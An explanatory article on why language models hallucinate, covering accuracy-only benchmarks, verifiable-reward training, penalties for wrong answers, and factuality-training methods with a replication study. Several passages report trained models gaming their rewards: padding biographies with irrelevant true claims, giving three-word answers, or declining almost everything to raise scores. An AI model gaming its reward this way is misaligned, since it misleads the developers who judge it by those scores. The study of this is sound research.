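Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Verifiable-reward training often uses the same scoring, and in several experiments it made models far less likely to decline to answer. Deducting points for rejected suggestions, as can be done with a coding assistant, gives the model an incentive to hold back when it is unsure.

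### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer earns $p$ points on average and declining earns 0, so answering is better however small $p$ is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the example of Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the date and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

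The paper traces such errors to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

Later training could replace those errors with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and DPO with reducing some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which fits the gains on TruthfulQA. They argue that models still guess because developers want high benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know"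 may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

This argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. They don't maximise accuracy alone, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of SimpleQA's questions. The incentive is more direct in verifiable-reward training, where the score is the reward the model learns from.

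### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. The instructions state a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline.

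The announcement of the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the SimpleQA results of two small OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. The last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 3 to the published percentages.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

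On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking. With either penalty in the table, a model that declined every question would beat both. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right only 46% of the time, so it still guessed too often for anyone who needs an answer to be more likely right than wrong.

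In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on more capable models, giving SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer comparing accuracy scores would reject it.

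The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. Now the double-checked version scored higher for every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the researchers instructed the model never to decline, so it chose the better of its two answers instead. The new scoring would therefore favour a more cautious system, but the result doesn't show whether developers would adopt it or how much a model trained on it would improve.

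The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the double-checking, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of their attempted answers were right, although the instructions set 75% as the threshold for answering.

### Would people use an assistant that declines?

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield agrees that thresholds would reduce hallucination but argues that they would ruin the product. If ChatGPT answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time, he expects many users would leave for a system that answers confidently. He also argues that checking whether an answer is reliable enough takes far more computing than guessing, and concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI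 are "fundamentally misaligned" with reducing hallucination.

Raters' behaviour partly supports him. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's overall score more than any other fault. Preference tuning can therefore create the same incentive to guess as an accuracy benchmark, if raters mark down "I don't know" and miss the errors in confident answers.

But 30% is an illustrative figure, and a high rate of declining on SimpleQA wouldn't carry over to ordinary use, because its questions are deliberately hard and people also ask assistants to write, edit and brainstorm. Instead of refusing, an assistant can also say "sometime in autumn" when it doesn't know the date, leave out a doubtful detail or ask for more context.

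A stated threshold also doesn't have to be high. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. A user who wants help with a pub quiz could ask for a best guess, while a hospital could set the threshold at 90%. The objection about computation is harder to dismiss, because the double-checking method takes at least three calls to the model instead of one, two for the answers and one to compare them. OpenAI had already argued in its announcement that identifying a model's limits can take much less computation than making it accurate. For example, a small model that can't process Māori can decline a question in Māori.

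Threshold scoring also requires a model to have a usable estimate of its own accuracy. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models' reported confidence did not reliably separate right answers from hallucinated ones across model families. Training with penalties could in principle improve those estimates, but adding a sentence about penalties to an existing model's prompt probably won't.

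### Reasoning models that answered more and erred more

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train them largely with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics and programming. OpenAI released two such models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, and in their system card it compared them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people.

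| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The hallucination rate on PersonQA doubled from o1 to o3, though accuracy rose by 12 points. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. The figures fit this explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer 37% of them and o3 only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge.

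These results are weak evidence about what verifiable rewards do. OpenAI had also trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its reasoning, so the comparison includes no model without that training. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to find the cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had published no further details of PersonQA. A few months later, gpt-5-thinking-mini, another reasoning model, declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily stop it from declining.

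Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, later retitled *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared six reasoning models, each paired with an ordinary model. The reasoning models hallucinated much more on three tests, including TruthfulQA. But only two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four had learned through supervised fine-tuning to imitate reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Those four models' results could reflect the harm Schulman predicted from imitating a more knowledgeable model.

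Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation. When right answers are rare, a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gets no signal from most attempts and a large signal from a few. If 1% of attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the training signal is about ten times its average, which makes learning unstable. The model also has to keep trying varied answers to find one that works. If it always gives the same wrong answer, every attempt earns zero, so training doesn't move it towards a better one.

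This explains why a model might fail to correct an error, but it doesn't fully explain why it would hallucinate more. A model that always said "I don't know" would also earn zero every time, and would be just as unlikely to change. The expected-score argument explains why hallucination would increase, because any guess that is sometimes right earns more on average than declining.

Other evidence suggests long reasoning itself isn't the main problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* ran three models at low and high reasoning settings on questions that compare two candidates. It separately tested whether the models knew the relevant fact about each candidate. The table shows the share of comparisons each model got wrong.

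| | Knew both facts: low → high | Knew one fact: low → high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% → 2.6% | 39.9% → 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 6.0% | 41.3% → 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% → 2.6% | 19.1% → 27.3% |

More reasoning removed most of the errors that Claude and DeepSeek made when they had both facts. It helped less when they were missing a fact, and even at the high setting they got more than a quarter of those comparisons wrong. Gemini's results changed little when it had both facts, and it had fewer than 90 questions in the second column at either setting.

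*PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall, but a larger reasoning budget didn't raise a model's rate. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. The training sequence may matter more. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models trained with only SFT or only reinforcement learning could make more factual errors than ordinary models, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced hallucination.

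### Answers to impossible questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide a cleaner test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* because they measured the same models before and after training. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. They tested the models on questions that have no answer and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

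All four models declined much less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of mathematics word problems with no solution before training and 8% after. In one example, the researchers removed a key detail from a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard with one erased. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked through the algebra and gave 37 as the erased number.

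The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, unsolvable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy, grade-school mathematics | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
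| Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition | 57% | 50% |

The training problems were all mathematical, so the jump on factual questions is striking. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to reason about what it doesn't know. But a model that had started to decline every factual question would score 100% on the second row, and the published tests wouldn't reveal this because all five with answerable questions were in mathematics.

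The training data were also imperfect. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite solvable problems as unsolvable ones, and about 13% of the rewrites in a sample they checked had failed. The best share of unanswerable problems also varied between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and needed 30%. At 50%, two of the four models lost about 10 points of accuracy on problems they could have solved.

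### Separate rewards for declining and being wrong

*TruthRL* changes the reward instead of the questions. A right answer earns +1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. By the expected-score argument, this sets the threshold at 50%. (The rewards in KnowRL set it at two thirds.)

The training algorithm samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If it samples one wrong answer and one "I don't know", ordinary right-or-wrong training gives both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. With the new rewards, "I don't know" is half a point above average and becomes more likely. If the algorithm instead samples a right answer and "I don't know", then "I don't know" is half a point below average and becomes less likely. The same rewards therefore train the model to decline questions it keeps getting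 wrong and to attempt those it can get right.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on that set and three others. The table shows the averages for all four.

| | With retrieved documents: right / wrong / declined | Without: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| RLHF | 42.9 / 49.6 / 7.5 | 20.7 / 57.8 / 21.5 |
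| Right-or-wrong rewards | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

With retrieved documents, TruthRL gave wrong answers to 18.8% of questions, compared with 47.7% for right-or-wrong training, a drop of 28.9 percentage points. Its accuracy was also 7.8 points lower, so TruthRL is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.

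After training with a right-or-wrong reward, the model almost never declined to answer, with or without documents to consult, as the theory predicts. It gave more wrong answers only when it had to rely on memory. When it could consult documents, it answered enough additional questions correctly that its errors fell.

Changing the reward for declining shows that developers can set the threshold. These are results for the questions from the training source, with retrieved documents:

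| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper recommends the middle setting because it has the best "truthfulness" score. That result isn't surprising, because the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same weighting as the middle reward. If the score also gave half a point for declining, the last row would win by about 51.6 to 49.2.

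Training a model to decline can easily make it decline questions it could have answered. One of the paper's baselines, R-Tuning, uses SFT to teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it never answered correctly in 256 attempts. After this training, the model declined 91.3% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before training.

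### Which training gets the credit

An assistant trained both ways may hallucinate less because of either kind of training, or because one outweighed the other. Neither o3's doubling of errors on PersonQA nor gpt-5-thinking-mini's lower error rate shows how preference tuning affected truthfulness. OpenAI could have changed the data, the rewards or the weight given to declining to answer, and the published scores can't separate their effects.

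The *TruthRL* table comes closer, because every row starts from the same model. RLHF changed the overall share of wrong answers by less than 5 points in either setting, lowering it in one and raising it in the other. Without documents, it cut errors from 44.5% to 35.3% on questions from the training source but raised them from 49.2% to 60.8% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The three-way reward cut errors by more than 30 points in both settings. This suggests that explicitly penalising wrong answers reduces errors much more than general preference judgements do, at least on short factual questions. But Llama 3.1 8B was already a tuned chat model, so the RLHF row measures the effect of further preference tuning. The table also doesn't measure which model people would rather use.

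The order of training also matters, because a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been tuned as an assistant when Shi and colleagues' training eliminated most of its refusals to answer. Olmo 3 7B, by contrast, declined slightly more requests for biographies after its final stage of training than before it.

A developer could separate the effects of preference tuning and verifiable rewards by training copies of one SFT model with preference tuning, verifiable rewards or both, and leaving a fourth copy unchanged. The developer would then measure each copy's win rate and its shares of right, wrong and declined answers on both answerable and unanswerable questions. If the copy with both made fewer errors than the copy with verifiable rewards alone, preference tuning would account for the difference.

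## Rewarding factual accuracy directly

On short questions, *TruthRL*'s penalty for wrong answers cut errors far more than general preference judgements did. Biographies and image descriptions have no answer key, so developers rewarding accuracy there must build it into the preferences or have a program check the claims. Papers on such methods report large falls in hallucination with little loss of helpfulness. But when Amatya and colleagues reproduced five of the methods in October 2026, none fully matched its published results, and on a shared benchmark none was much better than the model it started from.

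### People correct the false parts

Two answers in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, so the label doesn't show which difference mattered. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) made pairs that differ only in their errors. They took about 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open model that answers questions about images, and had people rewrite every segment that didn't match the image. They then used the corrected answer as the preferred one and the original as the rejected one. The answers averaged 64 words, with an average of 2.65 corrections.

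The researchers then trained Muffin with a version of DPO that gives the corrected words extra weight:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \log p_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$ given everything before it, $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus five times the number of corrected ones. If 10 of the 64 words in an answer are corrected, they carry 48% of the weight instead of 16%.

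People then checked the answers to 146 test prompts for hallucinations. The middle column shows Muffin after supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of questions about images with human answers, but without training on the corrections.

| Answers with a hallucination | Muffin | SFT only | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| About objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| About positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
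| About numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| Of any kind | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the paper's abstract is for objects only. The reduction across all kinds of hallucination was 26%, and SFT accounts for half of it. The other half is a difference of 14 answers out of 146, so part of it may be due to chance. The corrections account for more of the reduction in hallucinations about objects and positions, which SFT alone did not reduce.

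Helpfulness changed little. On LLaVA Bench, which GPT-4 grades, Muffin's score rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation but fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed descriptions and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning.

In *FLAME*'s pilot experiment, by contrast, more accurate preferred answers, which were biographies written with Wikipedia's help, made the model hallucinate more. The difference is probably that Muffin receives the image as input. Correcting "two dogs" to "one dog" trains it to rely on that image, whereas a corrected birth date may be a fact the model never learned. If so, corrections would work better on closed-domain errors than on open-domain ones.

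*KuaFu* (2026) reports another large closed-domain gain. It used reinforcement learning with a reward model that checked answers about long records of user behaviour against the original text. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the answers remained about as complete as before.

### F-DPO: flipping the labels

Correcting answers by hand is slow, and developers already have large sets of preference pairs. F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, repairs such pairs automatically. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. To create more pairs with a clear factual difference, the researchers also had a language model insert two or three errors into correct answers. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 contain one factual and one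 hallucinated answer.

Those 20,000 pairs also get a stronger push during training. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 100. Ordinary DPO mostly stops working on a pair once the model clearly favours the winner. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair whose gap $h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ has reached 30 gets about 5% of the maximum weight. F-DPO still gives it more than 99.9% if the pair has a factual difference, so training keeps widening the gap.

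The researchers applied ordinary DPO and F-DPO to seven models already tuned as assistants. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 10 for factuality and, separately, for helpfulness. Answers that scored below 5 for factuality counted as hallucinations.

| Start → DPO → F-DPO | Hallucination rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% → 8.0% → 0.8% | 7.90 → 8.13 → 8.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% → 30.2% → 8.4% | 4.76 → 5.92 → 7.07 |
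| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% → 23.8% → 8.2% | 7.21 → 7.33 → 8.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% → 29.0% → 15.4% | 5.57 → 6.36 → 7.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% → 40.0% → 30.0% | 4.51 → 5.02 → 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% → 9.2% → 6.8% | 7.30 → 7.34 → 7.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% → 14.2% → 11.6% | 6.79 → 6.98 → 7.23 |

Ordinary DPO made all seven models more helpful but five of them less accurate. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on both measures in all seven, although Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated more than it had before preference tuning. Flipping the labels without changing the loss lowered the hallucination rate in all five models tested that way, for example from 23.8% to 17.6% in Qwen2 7B. Some of the harm from ordinary DPO therefore came from labels that favoured the answer GPT-4o-mini rated as less factual.

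The same model labelled the training data and graded the results. It was also instructed to label vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, so the F-DPO model may have learned to score well in ways that have little to do with truth. In one published example, the models were asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption, and neither answer contained much to fact-check. The ordinary DPO model went along with the request and scored 1 for factuality because its answer promoted illegal acts, while the F-DPO model mostly refused and scored 9.

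The gains almost disappeared on AlpacaEval's prompts, where most of the models rarely hallucinated to begin with and every F-DPO model ended within about 2 points of its starting hallucination rate. TruthfulQA provides better evidence, at least about popular misconceptions, because its multiple-choice version can be scored without a judge. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on it fell from 50.0% to 47.2% with ordinary DPO and rose to 58.5% with F-DPO.

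### Letting a program count the facts

Min and colleagues estimated that having people check one long answer costs about $4, so several methods use an automatic claim checker instead. In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) used GPT-3.5 to split answers into claims and check them against Wikipedia. They labelled a whole answer good if its F1 score, with $K$ at 100, was above 0.75, and a sentence good only if every claim in it was supported. They trained on these labels with a method related to DPO that uses a good-or-bad label for each answer instead of pairs of answers, and mixed in general preference data from UltraFeedback to keep the model helpful.

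Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, showed what can go wrong without such a counterweight. They first ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the answer that had the higher claim precision as the preferred one. Then they tried reinforcement learning, in which a program scored each new answer:

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + a\,\log(1+S) + b\,w$$

$S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's and 0 otherwise. The researchers could switch the second and third terms on or off with $a$ and $b$. The table shows averages across six tests, and GPT-4o judged the win rates.

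| Training | Claim precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best factual scores was the least preferred. An early version shows why. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it said that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed correct facts about immigration law, each of which raised its score. Adding the judge's preference to the reward for precision lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points.

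Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a different method to remove the incentive to pad answers. An answer earns 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise, so adding claims can't raise the score but can lower it. A bare "I don't know" would also earn 1, so the training includes a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

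In Qwen3 8B, this reward lowered the share of false claims in long answers by 39.3% and AlpacaEval scores by only 1.4%. The paper gives two different starting rates for false claims, 76.2% and 61.9%, so the drop in percentage points is unclear. When the model was trained on a claim-by-claim score instead, its AlpacaEval scores fell by 22.8%. The researchers planned to stop training if the score on any skill test dropped by more than 10%, which may have helped protect helpfulness.

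Two other methods focus on short questions. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the rewards described earlier, which score declining higher than a wrong answer, and adds a check on the facts in the model's reasoning. On 300 SimpleQA questions, one 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Its correct answers stayed at 1.7%, so the entire improvement came from declining more often.

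*FAITH* (2026) asks the model a question several times to estimate whether it can answer it correctly, then adds that estimate to the prompt. It trains the model with PPO to respond in line with the estimate, and uses a second model to correct the answers with retrieved documents.

These reinforcement learning methods are closer to verifiable-reward training than to preference tuning. They are still relevant to whether preferences about facts can reduce hallucination, because such preferences are also meant to reward accuracy.

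### Five methods tried again

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each result in its original setting. They call Chen and Kulikov's method FactGRPO.

| Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: claim precision, biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME: win rate against standard tuning | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained: change in F1, in points | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model: SimpleQA accuracy when it answers | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
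| FactGRPO: claim precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: precision gain from PPO, in points | +1.2 | +0.3 |

A replication of FLAME found a smaller accuracy gain over standard tuning, 2.6 points instead of 5.6. FLAME's claim that its method doesn't reduce helpfulness did not hold up. The replication team had to use different reward models and a newer judge, so they can't say for certain why the win rate was lower.

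In an independent test, the standard training that FLAME set out to improve gave almost the same results as Lin and colleagues had reported. DPO beat SFT in 73.9% of comparisons (72.9% in the original) and lowered the precision of biographies by 2.3 points (2.4 in the original). The test therefore gave more support to the finding that preference tuning can raise helpfulness while lowering accuracy than to FLAME's proposed fix.

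FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. The failed retraining left out the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had themselves found no gain without that data. The fact labels may therefore not be enough by themselves.

KnowRL's published score more than doubled, but it counts only the questions the model answers. The released model declined 93.0% of 500 questions, compared with 10.2% before training. Its right answers fell from nine to two, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% (9 of 449) to 5.7% (2 of 35).

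FAITH's full system gained about 10 points in the original paper, nearly all from the correction stage. Amatya and colleagues left that stage out because they lacked its data. They wrote to all five teams about discrepancies, and only FAITH's team had replied by the time they finished. That team supplied the missing data and confirmed that one configuration was lost.

### One model, one benchmark

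The researchers then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the results the same way. The figures for precision and supported claims are for biographies.

| | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA: right | Claim precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
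| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

FAITH has the best precision only because its biographies are about three words long. FactGRPO made a small but statistically significant gain of 0.017 in F1 on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. Otherwise, no method significantly improved on the original model.

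FactGRPO more than tripled wrong answers on SimpleQA, and FAITH raised them sixfold. Both increases were already present after the supervised stage, before any reinforcement learning. The later stage of each method generally changed little, whether it used reinforcement learning or fixed preference data.

FLAME may be more effective than the paper suggests. On SimpleQA, it declined to answer more often, which cut wrong answers by about a quarter, from 154 to 117 in 1,000, while it gave almost as many right ones. The significance test covered only accuracy, so it couldn't detect this improvement. The drop is fairly unlikely to be chance, though it is one comparison among many.

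### Paid for length, format or brevity

Amatya and colleagues blame the rewards, which a model can increase without becoming more accurate. FAITH's reward model accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer, and its supervised examples are a few words long, so the model learned to give short answers. KnowRL's reward is designed for questions with known answers and gives little guidance on questions that need long answers, where the model made more claims and a smaller share of them were true. FactGRPO deducts a full point if the reasoning isn't in the required format. When the researchers scored every model with every reward, the original model's answers scored higher than FLAME's on FLAME's own reward.

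A model can earn a high reward by making true but irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then described how garden designers consider climate and soil and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. A real attempt at a biography, with the original model's typical 35% precision, would score about 0.34. Chen and Kulikov's preference term is supposed to prevent this, but it adds at most 0.1, so the evasive answer still scores much higher.

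The run that produced this example was missing the preference term by mistake, but a second run with the full reward behaved much the same.

It is less clear whether the training made padding more common. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but also in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produced them. Removing these claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the original model. On AlpacaEval's factual instructions, it lowered precision by 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the original model. So the reward clearly favors padding, but 400 training steps may have been too few for the model to exploit this consistently.

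### How fragile the scores are

The reproduction also shows how much a factuality score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model.

| Change in the measurement | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Leave out irrelevant claims | Precision falls 4–7 points on biographies, 11–15 on factual instructions |
| Check against the person's Wikipedia page instead of web search | Precision falls about 20 points |
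| Use gpt-oss-120b as judge instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of TruthfulQA verdicts change |
| Change $K$, the number of claims expected | F1 moves by more than 0.1 |

Apart from the drops caused by FAITH and FactGRPO, these effects are larger than any difference between the trained models and the original. The switch to Wikipedia also affected the models unequally. It moved FLAME and FactGRPO from below the original model to above it, and for FactGRPO the difference was statistically significant. Even an exact repeat adds noise, because two runs of the claim extractor produced identical lists for fewer than half of the answers.

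Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many "unsupported" claims are therefore true, but the search found no evidence for them. If those rates applied to the original model's biographies, about 57% of its claims would be supported, not 35%. A model trained on such a checker may learn to avoid true but obscure facts as well as false ones.

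The relevance filter makes similar mistakes. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in the first row of the table are upper limits.

### What the reproduction leaves open

The benchmark covers one model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already preference-tuned. The experiment therefore shows the effect of further factual training on a finished assistant, but not the effect of using factual preferences from the start. The original model also declined to answer 81% of the SimpleQA questions, which left few errors there to remove.

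The training was also lighter than in the original papers. The researchers trained small adapters (sets of added parameters) instead of the whole network, and ran each method once. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published run. In the reproduction of its original setting, it gained 1.1 points on biographies, compared with the 21.2 reported in the paper. Amatya and colleagues accept that a run with a tenth of the budget is not a test of the method itself.

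Some outside evidence suggests that the full budget matters. The claim-by-claim reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for comparison resembles FactGRPO's without the preference term, and it considerably reduced false claims in Qwen3 8B. It also caused the 22.8% drop on AlpacaEval. Chen and Kulikov had found a similar drop when they rewarded precision without judging which answer was better. Sustained training on fact scores probably reduces measured hallucination, but keeping the answers helpful requires either a second reward for helpfulness or a reward that padding can't raise.

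The evidence also comes mostly from smaller models. FLAME used a model with 70 billion parameters, but the largest in the F-DPO experiments had 14 billion, and the other four reproduced methods used models of about 8 billion or fewer. Larger models store more facts and may be better at detecting when they lack one, so the same rewards could work better on them.

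## Deployed chat assistants from GPT-4o to late 2026

The companies that run chat assistants train much larger models than those used in most experiments on factual rewards, and they report falling error rates in their own tests. OpenAI tested its models on ordinary ChatGPT requests with web search available and found that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were wrong, compared with 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's. Outside tests with harder questions show much higher error rates, sometimes for the same model. No published test separates the effect of preference tuning from that of other training, but some show whether accuracy and helpfulness changed together between releases.

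### Errors on ordinary ChatGPT requests

OpenAI published the ChatGPT figures in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025. The test used real user requests, with browsing switched on.

| | Wrong claims | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
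| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |

The last column can be calculated from the others if the first is a share of all claims pooled together. For GPT-4o, that gives 6.8 × 0.129/0.871, or about 1.0.

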